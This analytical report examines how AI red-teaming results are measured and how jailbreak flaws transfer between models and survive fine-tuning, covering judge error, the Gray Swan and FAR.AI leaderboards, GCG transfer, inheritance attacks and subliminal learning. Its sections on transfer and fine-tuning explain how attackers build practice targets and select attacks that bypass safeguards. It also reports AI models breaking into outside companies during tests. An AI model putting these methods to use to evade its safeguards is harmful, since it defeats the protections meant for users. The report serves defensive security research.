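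Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

When successes are rare, nearly all replies are harmless, so even a small false-positive rate f produces many false alarms. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked its automated judge against human labels for 600 replies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies.

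Suppose this judge marks 1,000 replies, of which ten are real successes. On average, it will find 7.6 of the ten and wrongly flag 22.8 of the other 990. The measured rate is 3.0%, three times the true rate, and three out of four reported successes are false. A model that never failed would still have a measured rate of 2.3%. When the true rate is high, the measured rate is too low. If 600 of the 1,000 replies were real successes, the measured rate would be about 47% instead of 60%.

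Testers who know t and f can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate, but they seldom know f precisely. The 2.3% estimate of f rests on eight wrongly flagged replies out of 354, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 4.4%. If f is at the upper end, wrongly flagged replies alone could produce a measured rate of 3%, with no real successes. When the measured rate is low, it is safer to have a person read every reply the judge flags, about 30 in this example.

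Human labellers also make mistakes. When the judge's label differed from the human one, FAR.AI's staff labelled the reply again without seeing either label. Their label matched the judge's in 18 of 84 cases.

Judge error can also create a difference between models where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. They cite a real case in which researchers noticed that their judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but seldom made this mistake with other models. Attacks that confuse a model into writing nonsense can cause the same problem. One team had to discard replies that its judge had counted as harmful, although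 they contained only a placeholder or an end-of-text marker.

### When testers find nothing

Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The testers can therefore put a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the rate. When every attempt fails, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

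A bound of 1% allows for as many as 10,000 failures in a million similar attempts. The bound also depends on the trials being independent. If the testers sent 30 prompts ten times each, and the flaw depends on the subject of the prompt, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and the bound is nearly 10%.

It also holds only for attacks drawn the same way as the 300. An adaptive attacker's chance of success may be far above 1% even though the calculation was correct.

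*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small sample when inputs come from a fairly stable population, as they do in ordinary use. The method estimates the probability that each query would produce the bad behaviour, rather than only recording whether it did. Even if all these probabilities are low in a test, the highest ones show how quickly queries become rarer as they become more dangerous. The researchers then extrapolate to the much larger number of queries a product will receive, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

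They forecast the risk from the single worst query, the share of queries whose risk exceeds a threshold, and the total risk across all queries. Their forecasts of the share above the threshold were accurate in tests where no query in the evaluation had crossed it. They measured the probability of particular telling keywords because any complete answer has a tiny probability. A log-normal curve, a common alternative to the statistical curve they used, moderately underestimated the most extreme queries and so greatly underestimated how often they would occur.

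The method requires testers to know what kinds of queries users will send after release, and to estimate how likely each query in the test is to produce a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimated those probabilities by sampling the model over and over. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes importance sampling, which takes less computation. Researchers steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers so that it produces many of them, then give each answer less weight according to how much the steering raised its probability. If steering made an answer 1,000 times as likely, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. Neither method predicts what an attacker will achieve, because an attacker can send queries unlike those in the sample.

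### Two public measures

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The quantities the testers are trying to estimate must be comparable, and the tests must measure them accurately. Developers' own figures often fail the first condition. VentureBeat compared what four companies had published about prompt injection in 2026, but a buyer could not rank the companies from those documents. Anthropic reported results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI tested connections to outside services with known attacks, Meta used AgentDojo, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

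Independent testers can at least give every model the same test. Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on TechCrunch reporting, gives the tracker's results for indirect prompt injection. FAR.AI had published a leaderboard of jailbreak costs in July.

| | Gray Swan: prompt injection | FAR.AI: universal jailbreaks |
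|---|---|---|
| Unit | Chance that an attacker compromises the model within 15 attacks | Cost of finding one attack that works on at least 75% of dangerous requests in a field |
| Strongest models | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5% | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: none found |
| Weakest models | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% | Grok 4.5, about $58; Gemini 3.1 Pro, about $278 |
| Useful for deciding | Whether to let a model read text written by strangers | Whether a model's safeguards stop attackers who recombine known tricks |
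| Leaves out | The deployer's own filters and limits on what the agent may do | Attacks that adapt to the target, and the work of building the search software |

The two tests in the table covered different generations of Gemini and different dangers, so their results don't conflict, even though a Google model appears to be the safest in one and among the least safe in the other.

### Reading Gray Swan's percentages

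Gray Swan's figure depends on the number of attacks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes it as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but calls all the percentages attack success rates and doesn't mention the 15 attacks. Its readers would naturally assume that 94 out of 100 attacks on Nemotron succeed. If the attacks were independent and equally effective, a 94.3% chance of compromise across 15 attacks would mean that each attack had about a 17% chance of success, and a 2.3% chance across 15 would mean about 0.16% for each.

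Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses several units. For help with chemical and biological weapons, it gives the chance of a break within one attempt, which was 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its public contests count breaks per attempt. In the November 2026 contest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break, at 11.4%. The contest's 11.4% and the injection test's 94.3% come from different attacks, so one figure can't be converted into the other. But 15 independent attempts, each with an 11.4% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 84% of the time, so much of the apparent gap could come from the difference in units.

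The injection figure is more relevant to the online shop. If its assistant reads product reviews, a dishonest seller can post several hostile ones and needs only one to work. At a 94.3% success rate, the shop should assume that the seller will succeed and prevent the assistant from doing anything seriously harmful. Even at 2.3%, it shouldn't give the assistant unlimited access to the payment system, because about 23 in a thousand such sellers would succeed.

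Gray Swan has business ties to the companies it ranks. According to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in Forbes' Bosnian edition, the company provides security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance. Its co-founder Zico Kolter is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have gotten Nvidia a good score. Outsiders can't fully check the results, though, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private to stop developers from training on them.

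### Reading FAR.AI's prices

FAR.AI's testers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each attack was first tested on eight requests in a given field. Attacks that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that did so again went on to the full set of 72. An attack that succeeded on 75% of those counted as a universal jailbreak for that field.

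Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks found another 385 and 231. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release, adds these up to 448 and 249 "distinct" jailbreaks. Many could be variants of a few ideas, and the technical report corrects for such overlap when it calculates an attacker's costs.

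Each headline price is an average, calculated by dividing the testers' spending on a model by the number of jailbreaks they found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also modelled a person who tries attacks in random order, screens each one cheaply and stops at the first that passes a longer test. For this attacker, a Grok jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 in the four fields where the search succeeded, or between $719 and $954 without the screening. Grok remains cheaper to break than Gemini under every assumption the team tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

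*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, claims more than the technical report supports. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every field tested. In the technical report, an attack counted if it was universal in at least one field. Attacks found by random search tended to work in only one field, and no attack was universal in biology. The announcement also puts the price at $24 in Grok's weakest field, cyber. But in the calculation for an attacker who wants just one jailbreak, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable fields, at $206.

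For the two models in which the search found no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI estimates that finding one by random search would cost more than $14,200, if one exists. This lower bound comes from the rule of three: no success in 1,000 random draws is still compatible with up to about 0.3% of combinations being universal jailbreaks, or roughly 300,000 of the more than 100 million that the building blocks allow. The same amount appears for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the search also found none, so it reflects how far the testers looked, not how strong a model is.

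The judge's errors also make the search look less successful than it was. At its average error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of real successes. If it missed them evenly, an attack that worked every time would score only 67%, too low to count as universal. The misses must have been less even than that, because the older Grok 4.3 yielded ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, finding none for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

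FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies because they cost too much to run at this scale, though it acknowledged that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. The testers also did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate. The models can still be compared because they all faced the same attacks. A company choosing a model for a public chatbot can conclude that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked protection against known techniques in July 2026, but not that the other two are secure. The shop would learn little about false refund claims from either result.

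### The charge of security theater

Feffer and Sinha based their warning about "security theater" on six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and the 2023 contest at DEF CON. Every exercise uncovered problematic or risky behaviour, but none led developers to withhold a model. Organisers published examples of that behaviour in only half the cases, and none disclosed the full cost. Developers often gave few details of their repairs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the repairs had worked.

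The review also found that employees who test a model may never recommend blocking its release, because that would conflict with their employer's interests, and that outside testers who would recommend it usually have no power to enforce it. If the developer has not set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, it can release the model whatever the result. Feffer and Sinha therefore propose that organisers answer a set of questions before they start, including how much risk they would accept and how they will judge whether the exercise succeeded.

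This is good evidence that the public couldn't rely on a company's announcement that it had red-teamed its model, but weaker evidence that the testing achieved nothing. The review covered six cases that became public by early 2024, and Feffer and Sinha acknowledge that companies may do more in private. Releasing a model can also be reasonable if the developer has fixed what the testers found. By July 2026, according to FAR.AI's announcement, one leading laboratory had delayed a launch until it could add stronger biological and cyber safeguards, though the announcement does not mention red-teaming's part in the decision.

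The same review contains the best reply to the charge. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise success rates but accept this use of red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof". If a developer claims that a model never reveals customers' addresses, a single case in which it does so disproves the claim, regardless of how typical the attack was, how many others failed or what the average user would have typed.

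An existence proof is most useful when testers can reproduce the failure and the consequences are serious. If the shop's testers have the exact messages, the model version and settings, and a payment record showing that the assistant paid a forbidden refund in three out of 20 attempts, the shop has enough information to start fixing the flaw. After the repair, engineers can repeat the attack and compare the result with the original three out of 20, though that figure doesn't estimate how often customers will get such refunds.

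## How flaws pass from one model to others

A tester who finds a flaw in the online shop's assistant may have found one that affects other companies too, because the shop's provider rents the same upstream model to many customers. The total harm depends on every product in which the flaw survives. A rough estimate of this downstream amplification adds up the products one at a time:

expected harm = s₁ × e₁ × c₁ + s₂ × e₂ × c₂ + … + sₙ × eₙ × cₙ

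Here s is the chance that the flaw survives in a given application, e is the exposure, or the number of attacks a year that would succeed if the flaw survived, and c is the consequence of one successful attack. Three hypothetical applications of the same model show how the terms combine.

| Application | s | e | c | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | 0.8 | 100 | £50 | £4,000 |
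| Recipe chatbot | 0.9 | 1,000 | £1 | £900 |
| Invoice-processing tool | 0.3 | 2 | £20,000 | £12,000 |

The invoice tool accounts for about 70% of the £16,900 total, although it is the least likely of the three to have the flaw and faces the fewest attacks. Counting the affected products would not show how much of the total comes from this one tool.

The total is an average. If all three products use the same upstream model, they will tend to have the flaw together or not at all, which leaves the average unchanged but makes a very bad year more likely. The estimate is also probably too low, because the multiplication assumes that attackers don't know where the flaw is, and news that an attack works on one product would bring more attempts on similar ones.

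Most research on the subject concerns s, the chance that a flaw survives. Two models may share a flaw because their developers introduced it separately or because one model is a modified copy of the other. Further training can also add or remove flaws.

### Attacks that work on separately trained models

An attack transfers when it is made for one model but also works on another. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) reported that short pieces of text could cause errors in several language models, although those models had all learned from the same dataset. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, a gradient search method, and described its attacks as universal and transferable. If they were right, an attacker could prepare an attack in private on a downloadable model and then use it on a commercial one.

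Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, later tried such attacks on 13 downloadable models and found that they often failed to transfer. Models that had learned to refuse by imitating good answers were easy to break, even though they turned down ordinary harmful requests. Models that had learned from preferences between answers, as in RLHF, were extremely hard to break, even with attacks designed specifically for them.

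That contrast may not hold for other versions of the attack. Tan, Wen and colleagues (*One Leak Away*, 2025) ran GCG directly on models that had gone through RLHF, and it succeeded on 45% of harmful requests with Llama 2 7B and 64% with Google's Gemma 7B. They made a separate attack for each request, which is easier than finding one attack that works on many. This may explain the difference.

Recent explanations of transfer are based on how models represent prompts internally. A model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, called hidden states or representations. Prompts that the model treats as similar tend to have similar hidden states. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared these representations in 20 downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

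They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then measured how much two models' lists overlapped. If the lists shared 50 prompts, they would contain 150 distinct prompts in total, and the overlap would be 50/150, or one third. Using harmless prompts kept the models' refusals from influencing the measure.

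Angell and colleagues then gave every model 10,329 jailbreak prompts and collected ten replies to each. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. The average of the ten scores was the jailbreak's strength on that model, and the highest score determined whether it had succeeded. When two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways, a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other well. Every highly similar pair showed this pattern, as did some dissimilar pairs. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

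The researchers ranked the prompts by their strength on the first model, then measured how well that ranking placed the prompts that worked on the second model above those that did not. The ranking could be perfect even if only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on the second model, as long as those ten were the strongest on the first, so the result concerns prediction more than the number of attacks that transfer.

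A second experiment gives better evidence that similarity between models helps cause transfer. Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers, using only harmless questions. The imitator's representations became more like the original's, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more effective on the original. Attackers may therefore be able to build a useful practice target from a model's answers to ordinary questions, even when its parameters are secret.

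Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied how a model's hidden state changes when an attack succeeds. They used GCG to produce 10,000 prompt suffixes for each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They also calculated each model's *refusal direction*, the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Earlier researchers had found that moving a hidden state in this direction makes a model refuse harmless prompts, and that moving it the opposite way makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

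An addition was more likely to work on new prompts if it pushed the hidden state strongly away from refusal. Prompts that started less far in the refusal direction were easier to break. Movement in other directions also mattered, but less, and its effect varied between models. Similarity in meaning between two prompts had little effect on whether an addition worked on both. Some additions failed on the request they were made for but worked on others, so a tester who tries an attack only on its original request could discard one that works elsewhere.

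Additions made for Llama 3.2 also worked better on Qwen than additions made for Qwen worked on Llama 3.2, the more resistant of the two. Attacks written by people showed a similar pattern in Gray Swan's contest on AI agents. Part of the gap may be because Qwen was easier to break, since additions made for it also spread most readily from one request to another. Testers who beat a well-defended model still have good reason to try the same attack on weaker ones.

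Defenders might also be able to use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether jailbreaks aimed at large models also work on small ones. If they do, a safeguard could use a small model to flag a prompt before it reached the large one, which costs more to run. In one of the paper's examples, a jailbreak made for Llama 3 70B also drew an unsafe reply from OPT-125m, a model more than 500 times smaller. But OPT-125m has no safety training to bypass, so its unsafe reply is weak evidence of transfer. A useful early-warning model would also have to avoid flagging harmless prompts.

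### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Fine-tuning starts with a copy of the upstream model's parameters, which is a more direct reason to expect shared flaws. Tan and colleagues studied an attacker who has white-box access to a public upstream model but cannot query a product that a company has fine-tuned from it. The attacker knows which upstream model the company used, but not the company's data or training method.

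Some companies announce which public model they used. If a company doesn't, an attacker may still be able to identify the model by querying the product. Tan and colleagues cite methods that do this with more than 90% accuracy, but the attacker considered here cannot query the product. The assumption that this attacker knows the public model is therefore most realistic when the company has disclosed it.

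The researchers fine-tuned eight public chat models, each with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, on each of five harmless datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics), producing 40 fine-tuned models. Before and after fine-tuning, the models refused nearly all harmful requests that came without an attack, and the Llama 2 models refused all of them, so a developer who tested only such requests would have seen no problem.

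To measure how many attacks passed downstream, Tan and colleagues used the *transfer success rate*:

transfer success rate = attacks that succeed on both models / all attacks

Suppose an attacker prepares 100 prompts, of which 60 succeed on the upstream model and 45 succeed on both models. The transfer success rate is 45%, which describes the attacker's overall success and depends partly on how well the attack works on the upstream model. Of the 60 prompts that succeed upstream, 75% also succeed on the second model. This percentage is the better guide to s in the formula for downstream amplification, because it includes only attacks that are known to work upstream.

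The researchers compared GCG with their own attack, designed to find prompts that would still work after a model was fine-tuned. The table gives the attacks' success rates for 100 harmful requests, averaged over the five fine-tuned models. The carry-over figures come from dividing the rates and are approximate, because the new attack's prompts could differ from one target to another.

| Upstream model | GCG: upstream | GCG: both models | GCG: carried over | New attack: upstream | New attack: both models | New attack: carried over |
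|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 24.4% | 54% | 87% | 69.6% | 80% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 9.4% | 39% | 82% | 62.6% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 12.4% | 36% | 96% | 75.8% | 79% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43% | 17.2% | 40% | 100% | 89.0% | 89% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 17.8% | 37% | 92% | 71.0% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30.0% | 56% | 100% | 86.2% | 86% |
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 24.4% | 38% | 100% | 67.2% | 67% |
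| Baichuan2 7B | 72% | 39.6% | 55% | 99% | 85.6% | 86% |

The new attack did better partly because it broke the upstream models more often, and partly because more of its successes still worked after fine-tuning. An automatic judge decided what counted as a success. Two people read 50 of these successes and found specific harmful content in 37. The other 13 were vague or incomplete, but none was gibberish.

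A high transfer rate alone doesn't prove inheritance, because the same attacks might work on any model. Tan and colleagues therefore tried attacks made with each upstream model on descendants of the others. GCG attacks generally worked best on models fine-tuned from the one used to make them. In a related test, they made GCG attacks with Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. The transfer success rate was 40.2% on models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B, but between 0.6% and 21.8% on descendants of the other seven upstream models. The lowest rate was for descendants of Llama 2 13B, which shares a developer and product name with Llama 2 7B but not its parameters.

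The new attack depended less on ancestry. Many combinations of unrelated source and target had success rates above 60%, though attacks prepared on Llama 2 13B averaged only about 37% on unrelated targets. Attacks prepared on Qwen 7B even worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own. DeepSeek's descendants were also easy targets for several other attacks, so this exception is only weak evidence against inheritance. But it does mean a company cannot rely on keeping its upstream model's name secret.

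The weakness also survived several changes that companies make before release. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware made little difference, and neither did adding a watermark to its text. RLHF after fine-tuning lowered the new attack's success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. On two models with 70 billion parameters, the rate was between 52% and 64%. Those two models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the upstream parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. In Llama 2 7B, the add-on amounted to about 0.06% of the model's parameters. Such a model remains close to its source, so it is unsurprising that the attack often still works. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter models could give different results.

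### Signs in the upstream model and a proposed defence

Someone could predict which attacks will survive fine-tuning without access to the fine-tuned model if the upstream model's hidden states differ between those attacks and the ones that won't survive. Tan and colleagues tested this with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that separates two groups of hidden states with a flat boundary. They trained the probe on attacks whose results on some fine-tuned models were known, then used it to predict which attacks would work on a fine-tuned model that was not used in training the probe.

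For Llama 2 7B, the probe was right about 75% of the time from roughly the 15th layer onwards, compared with 50% for guessing if half the attacks in the test survived. The prediction worked even when the unseen model had learned mathematics and the others had not. The paper calls the attacks that survived and those that didn't "linearly separable", but at 75% accuracy the two groups overlap considerably.

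More accurate probes were not always better at guiding attacks. Two probes that could draw curved boundaries were 80.5% and 82.7% accurate, but when the researchers used them to guide the new attack, it succeeded only 2% and 3% of the time, compared with 69% for the flat boundary. High accuracy doesn't show that a probe has found the feature that makes an attack survive. The flat boundary's success in guiding attacks is stronger evidence that it tracks a real feature.

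Existing defences helped only modestly. A filter for unnatural text stopped none of the new attacks because their wording looked ordinary enough to pass. Circuit Breakers, the best of the existing defences on some of the models, reduced the success rate for Llama 2 7B from 69.6% to 54.6%. Tan and colleagues propose a different defence, PGP-Guard, in which a company secretly reorders and rescales the upstream model's parameters before fine-tuning it. The changes cancel out, so the altered model gives exactly the same answers as the public one, but the attacker can study only the public version.

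This defence cut the new attack's success rate to between 16.4% and 33.8%, depending on the upstream model. The researchers also tried guessing the secret alteration. Each attempt took about 12 hours of graphics-processor time, and the best of ten guesses gave an average success rate of 29.9% across three upstream models.

The explanation for this improvement is incomplete. Before fine-tuning, the altered copy gives the same answer as the public model to every input, so any attack that works on the public model must also work on the copy. Any protection must therefore appear during fine-tuning. Reordering the parameters shouldn't make ordinary training produce a different model, though rescaling them could. It would help to know how each change affects the result on its own, and whether the defence works outside the laboratory that proposed it. There is reason for caution, because most of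 the 12 other defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed once attackers adapted to them. An attacker who could query the protected product might do better than one who guesses blindly.

Tan and colleagues report no noticeable loss of usefulness in tests of Llama 2 7B. Accuracy on school mathematics was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it. The share of answers containing valid code fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one programming dataset and from 100% to 96.1% on the other. A company selling a coding assistant would want to investigate these small declines, especially because the tests checked only whether the code was well formed, not whether it worked.

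### How harmless training can weaken safeguards

In the experiments on inheritance, the upstream model already had the weakness, but fine-tuning can also create one. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless and the developer has no bad intentions. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about contracts might also make it easier to misuse.

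Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Accidental Vulnerability* by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets, then trying three kinds of automated jailbreak on each version.

| Fine-tuning data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% |
| General harmless instructions | 20.4% |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% |
| Law | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
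| Harmful answers, first dataset | 42.5% |
| Harmful answers, second dataset | 61.7% |

The harmful datasets clearly weakened the model, but there is much less evidence that the other four did. All the published percentages fit a test with 80 prompts for each kind of attack, or 240 attempts in total. If so, the original model failed 45 times and the versions trained on law and on cybersecurity each failed 52 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The specialist datasets were also small (476 to 1,131 examples), so longer training might have had a larger effect.

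Standard tests would not have revealed the damage from harmful data. On MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, the most vulnerable version scored 66.5%, compared with 68.0% for the original. It did slightly better than the original on school mathematics. A company that downloaded this version and checked only its general ability would probably have been satisfied.

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) studied fine-tuned models that others had already published on Hugging Face. They compared eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B with Meta's own safety-trained chat version on 15 benchmarks. In the table, a negative number means that a model scored worse than Meta's version. The column for hacking requests shows how safely each model handled them.

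| Public model | Safety | Hacking requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B before chat and safety training | −17.5 | −34.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −5.4 |
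| Average | −4.9 | −4.8 | −9.5 |

The average makes ordinary fine-tuning look more dangerous than these results justify. It includes Meta's model from before safety training and Abliterated, a version whose maker tried to remove its refusals. Without those two, the average loss is 3.3 points for safety and 0.8 for hacking requests. Much of the remaining loss comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO. Without that model too, the average safety loss is 1.1 points, and the remaining models handle hacking requests 5 points more safely than Meta's version.

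Abliterated lost only 1.9 safety points, either because the attempt to remove refusals had little effect or because the original small model refused too few of these requests for the change to lower the score much.

Among the models related to Qwen3 1.7B, Han and Takahashi found no average drop in safety. Those models got worse mainly by refusing more harmless requests. Across the sample, the effect of fine-tuning varied too much for a company to infer a fine-tuned model's safety from its upstream model or from an average. The sample cannot be used to estimate how often fine-tuning weakens safeguards across Hugging Face, because the researchers favoured well-documented models and deliberately included unsafe ones.

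Fine-tuning can also introduce flaws that a chatbot's attack success rate would not capture. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model also descended from Llama 3.1 8B. Both had to decide whether scripts for PowerShell, a Windows administration tool, were malicious. The same small group of components played a large part in both models' decisions, which suggests that Foundation-Sec inherited this mechanism rather than learning a new one.

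Foundation-Sec classified ordinary scripts more accurately than the Llama chat version. But when Fetterman rewrote some malicious scripts without changing their behavior, Foundation-Sec misclassified several as harmless, while the Llama chat version made no such errors. Specialist training had apparently made Foundation-Sec's classifications depend too heavily on the usual spelling of suspicious commands. Testing on more scripts like those in the training data would not have revealed the problem, and changing the instructions to fix one weakness sometimes created or worsened another.

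### Traits hidden in another model's output

Developers often fine-tune a model on text written by another model, because this is cheaper than paying people to write examples. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that such text can pass on a trait it doesn't mention, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, they gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a "student" model on them, the student also developed a liking for owls.

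Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, and the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through problems instead of producing numbers. A person reading the data would have found nothing about the trait to remove. An attacker could use this to poison training data deliberately, but the effect can also occur without one.

Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, a small training step on a teacher's output moves a student towards the teacher if both started with the same parameters. The numbers presumably contain traces of the teacher's parameters that have little effect on an unrelated model.

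This need not conflict with the results of Angell and colleagues, who made models from different families more alike by training one on the other's answers. Those answers were ordinary and meaningful, so they could teach the student how the other model organises information in general. Cloud and colleagues tested whether a specific trait could pass through data unrelated to it, but didn't establish whether weakness to a particular jailbreak can spread in the same way. A developer who uses a fine-tuned model to write training data for others from the same base should still test those models for the teacher's known faults, because inspecting the data may not be enough.

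### When fine-tuning removes a flaw

In experiments by Tan and colleagues, between 44% and 64% of the GCG attacks that had worked on an upstream model no longer worked on its descendants after harmless fine-tuning. A company that retested its fine-tuned model with old attacks might conclude that training had repaired about half of the flaws.

New attacks, made by running GCG directly on the fine-tuned models, succeeded on about 50% of requests on average, compared with 48% on the upstream models. Fine-tuning changed which attacks worked, but an attacker with full access could still find about as many. The old attacks depended on details of the upstream model that fine-tuning happened to disturb.

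Training aimed at safety did somewhat better. Adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data cut the new attack's success rate by 3 to 20 percentage points, depending on the upstream model. Adding 1,000 examples that labelled the intention behind a request cut it by 11 to 25 points. Even so, the attack succeeded on at least 47% of requests for every upstream model.

Some fine-tuned models become safer. In Han and Takahashi's comparison, Vikhr-Instruct improved on both safety measures, though it lost 5.4 points of general ability. Han and Takahashi also propose a small add-on that strengthens refusals. Developers can extract it once from a safety-trained model and attach it to that model's descendants without further training. It raised the average safety score of the Llama models by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points they had lost. The result suggests that models from the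 same family can share repairs as well as flaws. On the Qwen models, safety gains came with a larger increase in wrongful refusals and a larger loss of general ability. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the add-on withstands attackers who adapt to it.

An estimate of s therefore depends on the attack used to measure it. 38% of working GCG attacks carried over to models fine-tuned from Gemma 7B, compared with 67% of working attacks from the stronger method. If attackers had the stronger method, a company that used the lower figure in the downstream amplification formula would underestimate the expected harm by more than 40%.

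## Shared data, components and suppliers as causes of simultaneous failure

Products can fail together even if none of their models was built from another. Their developers may have trained on the same web pages, downloaded the same model file, installed the same software library or hired the same contractor. In 2026, models from three competitors, Anthropic, Google and Meta, broke into outside companies during tests that involved the same contractor, Irregular.

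### The supply chain of a shop's assistant

Suppose the online shop rents its assistant's main model from a provider that trained it on public web text. The assistant judges photos of damaged goods using a small image model from a public hub such as Hugging Face. The shop has attached an adapter to the image model, a small add-on that somebody else trained. An open-source library passes messages between the shop's software and the main model and holds the passwords needed to do so. The last column of the table shows what testers would notice if they attacked only the finished assistant.

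| Link in the chain | Who else may depend on it | Possible fault | What the testers would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Other developers who train on it | An attacker plants text that teaches a hidden behaviour | Nothing, unless they happen to set it off |
| Main model | The provider's other customers | Weak safeguards | Many of the failures |
| Provider's service | The same customers | An outage | Nothing until it happens |
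| Image model and adapter | Everyone who downloads them | Somebody has tampered with the files | Nothing, unless they happen to set off the change |
| Software library | Every application that installs it | A new version steals passwords | Nothing, because the assistant answers as usual |
| Library maker's release system | All users of the library | An attacker uses it to publish a false version | Nothing |
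| Shop's instructions and refund rules | Nobody | The assistant pays forbidden refunds | Most of the failures |

Testers in this position are best at finding mistakes in the shop's own work, which harm only the shop. They would need a list of the components and their versions before they could start looking for most other mistakes.

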